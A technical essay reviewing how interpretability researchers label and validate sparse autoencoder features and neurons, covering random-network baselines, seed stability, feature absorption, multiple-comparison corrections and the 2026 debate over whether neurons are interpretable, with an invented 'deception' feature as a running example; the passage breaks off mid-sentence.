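Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. EleutherAI describes another that activates on a seemingly random mix of function words and punctuation but promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself", so a useful label would be "promotes female pronouns".

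To score labels of this kind, Paulo and colleagues generate text with and without an intervention on the feature. A scorer model then estimates how probable the label *z* is after reading each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without})\big]$$

The intervention score is high if intervening on a feature makes its label much easier to guess from the text the model generates. Strong interventions can inflate the score by making the model repeat itself, so comparisons are fair only between interventions that disturb the output by the same amount. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. Some features may therefore seem impossible to label only because their labels were based on what activates them instead of how they affect the output.

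For a "deception" feature, a label based on what activates it could be entirely different from a label based on how it affects the model's output. The feature may fire when the model reads about fraud but do nothing to make the model deceive anyone, or it may contribute to a lie but fire on text with no obvious connection to lying. Anyone who publishes the label needs to state whether it describes what activates the feature or what the feature does.

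### What a published label should report

A single score is not enough, partly because it may not be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value below 0.5 counts as poor. When they redrew only the random sample of examples, reliability was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and about zero for the score that Bills and colleagues used. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

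Average scores changed much less, so looking only at averages can hide the problem. Detection was robust to rewording the label (0.82 and 0.93), but fuzzing was not (0.24 and 0.27). A paraphrase should not affect whether a label is right, so this is a poor result for fuzzing, the test that agreed best with human ratings.

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the text collection and the explainer model, state how they chose the examples and how many times they drew them, and give at least one measure of stability. That would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that a label is correct. For that, a published label needs at least four more things:

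- Results on held-out data, which played no part in writing the label and which cover weak activations as well as strong ones.
- Results on hard negatives, meaning inputs that resemble the concept without containing it. For "deception", these would include honest news reports about fraud.
- Results on newly written inputs, from a person or model that has seen the label but not the unit's top examples.
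- Precision and recall, with the counts behind them and the frequency of the concept in the test data.

The invented "deception" feature, with a precision of 0.40 and recall of 0.80, shows why all four matter. Suppose it also fires on 45 of 50 honest reports about fraud, but on only 12 of 50 newly written sales chats in which the seller lies. The label "deception" would then be hard to defend, and "text about deception" would be the obvious label to test next.

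## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines?

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires even if the feature reflects nothing the network learned. One check is to run the same procedure on something random and see how far the scores fall. When researchers tried this with random networks and partly random autoencoders, some standard scores fell surprisingly little.

### The early case for features

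Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a good set of features: people can say when each feature is active, its effects on later layers fit that description, and the features together account for much of what the layer does. They studied a few features closely and argued that each was a specific causal unit that matched no single neuron. They then argued that the typical feature among the 4,096 in one autoencoder was also interpretable. Templeton and colleagues made a similar case for Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a language model rate how well each feature's label matched the text that activated it, and found that greatly strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

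This is good evidence for the features that people studied closely, because different kinds of test agreed, but much weaker evidence for the millions that nobody has examined. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description. High ratings can't settle that without a baseline, because we don't know how often a feature would get the same rating if there were nothing to find.

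### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest in the same way. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random ones, redrawn every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

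A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. At smaller model sizes, the randomised networks scored worse relative to the trained ones. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

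The features themselves were less alike. One feature in an untrained copy of the largest model fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. The label "the word 'trainers'" would be accurate and would score well under fuzzing, even though the feature does nothing that a text search couldn't do.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by looking at how a feature's activity is spread over distinct tokens. If a share *p*ₜ of its total activation falls on token *t*, the spread in bits is

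$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on a single token has a spread of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. In trained networks, the spread grew from early layers to late ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, it was generally lower and didn't grow in this way.

Firing on many different tokens isn't enough evidence on its own, because the control's features did that too and had bad labels. The trained network stood out because some of its features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This suggests an easy check for a "deception" feature. If most of its activity falls on "lie", "fraud" and "fake", a list of those words would be a simpler explanation than a concept of deception.

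### Is a random network a fair baseline?

As the probing experiments showed, random weights can preserve information in the text, so an autoencoder may find something real in a random network. Suppose the embeddings are built from a few active concepts with strengths **z**, using directions that form the columns of a matrix *D*. Multiplying them by any random matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = W(D\mathbf{z}) = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

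The concepts have new directions but the same strengths, so the result is as sparse as before. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their results. They also found signs in toy data that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

The objection is right, and the "trainers" feature is selective for a word. The experiment shows that a high label score isn't evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the labels are false.

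Other scores do separate trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders with about 16,000 features on a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained network, but its features did significantly better on tests that used concepts that people had marked, such as the profession described in a biography. The untrained network's features did about as well as its raw activations, or worse.

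Part of that gap comes from the networks rather than the autoencoders. A probe on the whole layer was 94% accurate in the trained network and 84% in the untrained one, so the untrained network had less information to find. The untrained network did better on one test, which measures whether removing the features for one class harms only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading because the probes started from different accuracies. Their results are good evidence that the features carry information that training added, but they don't show that the autoencoder divided that information into the right pieces.

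### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. They built three versions, each restricting either the decoder's directions or the encoder that sets the features' strengths:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns freely.
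- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only each feature's firing threshold and direction.

If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the right features, a fully trained one should easily beat all three baselines. But the baselines nearly matched it on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and scored slightly higher on editing (0.73 against 0.72).

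The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that reads only the one feature most related to a concept. To test editing, the researchers take the sentence "Paris is in France", replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The editing score is the average of the success rates for changing the chosen fact and for preserving the others.

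These are the results for one popular design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline result combines the best scores of different baselines. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across two models, three layers and two designs. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference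 is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never move Paris to Japan and would always leave the language alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor, since it improves on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained autoencoder does. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close there because hardly anything worked, so we can't learn much from those layers about whether the trained features are better.

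Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, but single neurons from the same layer are a stronger baseline, scoring 0.65 in SAEBench. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.66 is about the same as the neurons' score, and the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72 is only a modest improvement. The comparison with neurons seems to me more worrying for anyone who hopes to find one feature per concept.

### How random are the baselines?

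The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Let **r** be a feature's random starting direction and **u** the direction of some concept, perpendicular to **r**. The autoencoder may learn

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

which has length one, stays within the limit, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Nearly every concept is available in this way. The layer has 2,304 neurons, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Almost any direction is therefore close to perpendicular to **r**, and a similarity of 0.6 is about thirty times what chance gives.

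Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a close match. A feature with a similarity of 0.6 could respond to the concept quite well, particularly because its encoder learns without restriction.

Under a stricter limit, which kept each feature's similarity to its starting direction at 0.95 or higher, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. A feature under this limit can reach a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a concept perpendicular to its starting direction. The directions still weren't fully random, and the version with fully random directions did much worse at editing.

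The interpretability result has a similar problem. A label written from a feature's activating text describes when the feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with restricted decoders could learn useful firing patterns, so it isn't very surprising that the soft-frozen version's labels were nearly as good as the fully trained autoencoder's. The version with a frozen encoder is a better test of labels, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. The fully trained autoencoder's average score was 0.90.

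Still, 30% is a lot for random firing patterns, so one feature with a good label score, picked from a large set, is poor evidence that training found anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and the results don't support much more than that. They recommend training the same baselines alongside every new design and reporting the gap on each score separately.

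### Recovering known directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, if there are any. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features and set its target number of active features to the correct value.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched (cosine similarity above 0.8) only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, found 99.9% of the directions.

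Real concepts vary widely in frequency, so a second dataset had a long tail, with some directions active in one sample in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare direction contributes so little to the total error that an autoencoder can keep the error low without recovering it.

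The artificial data is only a rough guide to language models, because its directions were active independently of one another and a real network may not pack them so tightly. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Still, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while finding almost none of the true directions. It also gives a reason to expect that autoencoders will have trouble finding features for deception by the model, since such deception may be very rare in the text used to train them.

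### The same data with a different seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If its features were the network's own units, two runs with different seeds should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

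Autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared 42% of their features when each had about 32,000 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30% when each had 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders and higher after longer training. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable across seeds than TopK, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of that kind had found over 90% agreement.

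Features that appear in only one training run can have good labels. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other run was a vague feature for characters inside longer words. So a researcher who finds no "deception" feature in one autoencoder might have found one with another seed. A good label also doesn't show that the feature is a unit the network needs.

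*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the instability look less serious. The team estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run and found that stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. Unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Groups of them nevertheless covered the same small subspaces of activation space from run to run, although the individual directions within those subspaces are partly arbitrary.

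Stability across training runs therefore seems a sensible requirement for a label meant to name a single feature. It isn't sufficient, because every run has the same training objective and may produce the same error. The runs also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from the GemmaScope team that all the autoencoders in that collection started from the same seed, so agreement between them can't count as replication.

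### Features with arbitrary gaps

Feature absorption is one mistake the objective encourages. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues identified it in 2024, and SAEBench includes a test for it.

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "mammal" along (1, 0) and "pig" along (0, 1), and a passage about pigs activates both neurons at 1. With a separate feature for each concept, both features fire and their total strength is 2. The autoencoder can do better with a single pig feature along (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs the same activations with a strength of 1.41. The "mammal" feature then fires on other mammals but not on pigs, because the "pig" feature has absorbed the mammal direction.

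Absorption can leave gaps that a person would not predict. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the other 5%. In their tests, absorption got worse as autoencoders got larger, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality.

This failure is a problem for safety monitoring. A "deception" feature could fire on most kinds of lie but not on insurance fraud, because a feature for insurance fraud had absorbed that case. Reading the passages on which the deception feature fires would not reveal the gap, since they would all fit the label. Finding the gap requires passages labeled for deception independently of the feature. SAEBench does the equivalent for spelling by training a probe for each first letter and checking whether other features supply what the main feature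 misses.

### The cost of searching millions of features

A large autoencoder gives a researcher many chances to find a feature that fits by luck. Suppose someone writes 20 prompts, half of them deceptive, and looks for a feature that fires on exactly the deceptive ones. A feature that fires on each prompt with a probability of one half, regardless of content, will match perfectly with probability

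$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

That is weaker evidence than it sounds when there are many features to search. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and if all of them behaved like this, about 32 would match perfectly by chance. If the researcher also accepted features with one or two mistakes, about 6,800 would qualify.

Real features fire much less often than this, so perfect matches by luck are far rarer. If each feature fires on a given prompt with probability 0.1, we would expect only about 0.001 perfect matches in the whole set. But researchers rarely require a perfect match. If they accept any feature that fires on at least five of the ten deceptive prompts and on none of the honest ones, about 19,000 of these features would qualify by luck.

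The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of features searched. With 34 million features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000000015. For features that fire half the time, a perfect match on 20 prompts fails this test, and the researcher would need a perfect match on 30. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features reported.

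Testing the selected features on new prompts is usually easier. Of the 32 features that matched by chance, we would expect only 0.03 to match perfectly on ten new prompts. The researcher has to fix the feature, its firing threshold and the scoring rule before looking at the new results, because otherwise the search continues on the new data.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty prompts written from two templates are closer to two observations than to twenty, because a feature that responds to a template's wording will fire on every prompt built from that template. Neither new prompts from the same templates nor a stricter threshold will show that the feature is responding to the wording. As with probes, the confirmation set should come from a different source.

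### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research is open to the same kind of error, and demonstrates it with a randomly initialised copy of BERT. Some of the many directions tested in its layers correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

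A correction for multiple tests would remove that result. Other false findings survive correction because the effect is real but has nothing to do with training. To catch those, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on *B* randomised versions of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 0.05 level. A researcher who searches for the best feature has to repeat that search on every random version.

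In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference. Even so, the comparison with guessing was very misleading. The trained layers do contain information about sentiment, but, as with the "trainers" feature, much of it was already in the words.

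The choice of baseline should follow from the claim:

| Baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Randomise the network | The text or the architecture produces the score without any learning |
| Randomise the autoencoder's directions | Any large set of directions would do as well |
| Shuffle the concept's marks and repeat the search | The match came from searching many features |
| Train with another seed | The feature depends on how training happened to start |

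Like the baselines for probes, none of these rules out a confounder such as crime.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues, more radically, that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, and that neither more data of the same kind nor better statistics will show which is correct. This agrees with the evidence on seeds, where a reproducible subspace can be divided into features in more than one way. The paper recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, except in exploratory work. That exception seems right, because searching 34 million features is a good way to find a candidate, as long as researchers don't treat the search itself as a test of that candidate.

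### Choices that analysts make

Even a single analysis involves choices that another researcher might reasonably make differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for circuits, which are sets of connections in a network that are supposed to explain a behaviour. The study used a standard behaviour of the small language model GPT-2, which is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

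Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find the circuit and how to score it, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

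Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the method found more than chance would produce, but less than a reader of any single analysis would assume.

The study covers one small model and one task, so its percentages can't be applied to sparse autoencoder features, but the same problem can arise with them. Someone who reports a "deception" feature has chosen a layer, an autoencoder, a firing threshold and a way to combine activations over a passage's tokens. Five layers, four autoencoders and three thresholds already allow 60 analyses. If the researcher tried all 60, readers need to know how many produced a feature that passed the test. It would help if a researcher who tried only one had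 chosen it before seeing any results and ran a few of the others afterwards.

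## What about the activations a label does not explain?

A label can do well on tests like these and still leave much of a unit's activity unexplained. The apparent size of this residue depends on how a researcher measures it. The invented "deception" feature fires on 200 passages, of which 80 are deceptive. Suppose its 20 strongest firings are all on deceptive passages, and its strength averages 5 on the 80 deceptive passages and 1 on the other 120.

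### Three figures for one feature

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Share the label explains |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 20 strongest firings | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| All firings | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Total activation | (80 × 5) / (80 × 5 + 120 × 1) | 77% |

Readers usually see a figure like the 100%, because explainer models often write labels from a unit's strongest examples and people then check the labels against those same examples. That figure leaves out 180 firings, only a third of which are on deceptive passages.

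The 40% figure counts every firing equally, whether it is barely detectable or the strongest. Raising the firing threshold slightly above zero could change the figure a lot, even though the feature would be the same.

The 77% figure gives strong firings more weight. That makes sense if later layers respond in proportion to a feature's strength, but it doesn't show how often the feature fires for some other reason. The choice of weights is also somewhat arbitrary. If each firing were weighted by the square of its strength, the label would explain 94% (2,000 / 2,120), assuming every firing had its group's average strength.

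All these figures can overstate how much the label explains, because they count all of the feature's activation on a deceptive passage as explained, even if the feature fired on an unrelated word there. They also leave out the 20 deceptive passages where the feature doesn't activate, so they can't replace recall.

It is more informative to divide the firings by strength. Here is one breakdown that fits the totals above:

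| Strength | Firings | On deceptive passages | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 6 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 34 | 30 | 88% |
| 1 to 3 | 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Below 1 | 90 | 10 | 11% |

Ignoring firings below 3 raises precision to 94% but lowers recall from 80% to 60%. The weakest firings still carry some information, since 11% of them occur on deception, eleven times the rate in the dataset. A reader can't work out any of this from a single score or from a method like network dissection, which discards all but the strongest 0.5% of activations.

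A unit may activate weakly on inputs its label doesn't cover for several reasons. Another concept's direction may overlap with the unit's and cause interference. The label may be too narrow, with the weak activations occurring on closely related concepts. Or the unit may have a second function that produces smaller activations. The label needs changing only in the last two cases.

### The cat and car neuron

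*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described the best-known case of residue, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Labelling it "cat face" would leave its responses to cars unexplained, and these are too strong for any threshold to remove. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity and helped persuade many researchers to look for directions or sparse autoencoder features instead of interpreting individual neurons.

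Residue can also be missing from the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT and found that the same unit suggested different concepts on different datasets. For example, a unit might look like a detector for sports results in one collection of text and for dates in another. A researcher who used only the first collection would report no residue, even after checking the whole range of activations, because that collection lacks the sentences that contradict the label.

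### The argument that the classic cases were misread

The cat and car neuron became controversial again in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic cases and that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks. He had helped to find those cases and had been pessimistic about neurons for years. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. On that reading, "cat face" was the wrong label, and the V shape also explains the activations on cars.

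Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from the same 2020 work. In this circuit, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later neurons to read back. He now reports that no later neurons read that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His other evidence from image models is experimental. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons, as the superposition account holds, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures. Instead, their neurons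 covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This test seems to be the strongest part of the essay because the superposition account could have failed it or passed it, although the result still depends on someone judging which mixtures are strange.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The earlier GPT-2 XL project that he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

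He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and qualifies the 90% in a long note. The number changes with the threshold for counting weak activations, with depth in the network and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as related, and says that including weak activations mostly adds related things. When he considered only strong activations in small samples he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

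The "deception" feature shows how much the threshold could matter. Above a strength of 3, 94% of its firings are on deceptive passages, so an auditor would probably say it has one main function. But most of its firings overall are on something else. Weak activations matter in this dispute because interference is usually weaker than a concept's own signal, so they are where we would most expect arbitrary overlap. An audit restricted to strong activations leaves out much of the evidence that could count against Cammarata's view.

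### Three tests on one model

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts.

They first tested whether removing the model's weak activations would harm its predictions. At each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that many of the weak activations have little effect on the output, and that a label that fails to describe them may still describe most of the neuron's effect.

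However, the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose it starts at 2.0, so a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would typically give the correct token about one three-hundredth of its former probability. Nothing suggests that the damage was this concentrated. But deception may be rare, so an average over ordinary text can't show that weak activations are unimportant for deception.

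The sparsity result also depends on how one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 92.2% leaves out an expert that processes every token. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. The post then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Sparsity as a percentage therefore doesn't mean that a person has few neurons to read. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before they arrived. (The Goodfire model may differ in this respect, because its routing depends less on which token it is handling.)

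In their second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that affected the output far more than the others. This is a better way to define "one job" than asking whether the activating texts look alike, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

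The analysis of modes includes random directions as baselines, which is the right kind of control. If the same pipeline also found one dominant role for most random directions, finding one for most neurons would mean little. If it did so clearly more often for neurons, that would show that training had aligned roles with neurons, but not that neurons are the best units available. The same limit applies to the rotation of AlexNet's units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. But in language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder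 features.

The third set of tests concerned descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Ablate the neuron, then put back activations simulated from the description | 73% of the restorable damage undone, where activations are strong |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger firing than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

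The simulation test is the most impressive of these because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model. It also measures the residue directly, at 27% of the restorable damage. An incomplete label can pass the other two more easily. The first is a detection test against random text, which a label can pass even if it is too broad. Writing text that activates a neuron very strongly shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but a neuron with a second function could pass just as easily.

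### Looking at what the neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Whenever a neuron in these layers is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its own activation, to the model's running activations. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these additions and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

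One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" as an output both in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases. Its automatic label doesn't mention that effect.

This finding helps explain the mixed inputs, but it measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. One figure is a share of sampled contributions to the output, and the other is a share of poles judged to have one main job. The output figure also doesn't make the unexplained activations harmless. If a security team used the "John" neuron to detect discussion of password cracking, Bible study would trigger it too. Similarly, a neuron might always add something like "dishonest" to the model's running activations, whether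 the model is reading about a fraud trial or lying to a customer. Its output would be coherent, but its firing would still be a poor sign that the model is lying.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect roughly this result if the neurons' labels are informative but leave some activations unexplained.

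### What the critics dispute

Most of the published criticism is about how much follows from these results. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the essay would give the public the wrong idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

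These comments date from October, before the companion paper, and "hunch" describes that paper's tests less fairly. The paper weakens Hilton's objection less. Someone could have a short description of every neuron, like a parts list, and still not know how hundreds of thousands of active neurons produce an answer.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects little superposition in MLP neurons, because the interference would create too much noise, but she expects something like it in the residual stream, the activations that layers read from and add to. If so, clean neurons would tell us little about features or probe directions found in the residual stream.

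Another objection is that labels written and tested on ordinary text may not hold in unexpected situations, a concern that Bolukbasi and colleagues' result supports. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate behaviour in such situations, including ones outside the training data.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe that models are easy to understand. According to Contrary Research, its product Ember, launched in December 2024, lets customers adjust a model's behaviour through the model's internal features. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in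 Cammarata's work. However, Ember used sparse autoencoders, so the essay argues against the approach behind Goodfire's earlier product. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent replications, but not to dismiss the results.

### Can an interpreter find a thread in anything?

A person or a language model can find something in common between almost any two sets of pictures. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, are both roughly symmetrical, and both have a V shape and two round, shiny parts side by side. If the interpreter is free to choose the shared property after seeing the activations, a neuron that responds to one concept and a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture may both get a single label.

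Recursive generalization makes this worse because it allows a chain of links. "Iy" leads to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but enough steps could connect almost any two concepts. The explanation is convincing only if someone observes the intermediate stages during training. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow this way, which is much better evidence than a chain constructed afterwards.

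We can measure how flexible an interpreter is by giving it fakes. A researcher takes activating examples from two unrelated neurons, mixes them, and presents them as the examples of one neuron. Let *f* be the share of these fakes that the interpreter accepts as having one job. If the interpreter accepts 90% of real neurons, and never rejects one that truly has a single job, the true share *u* satisfies

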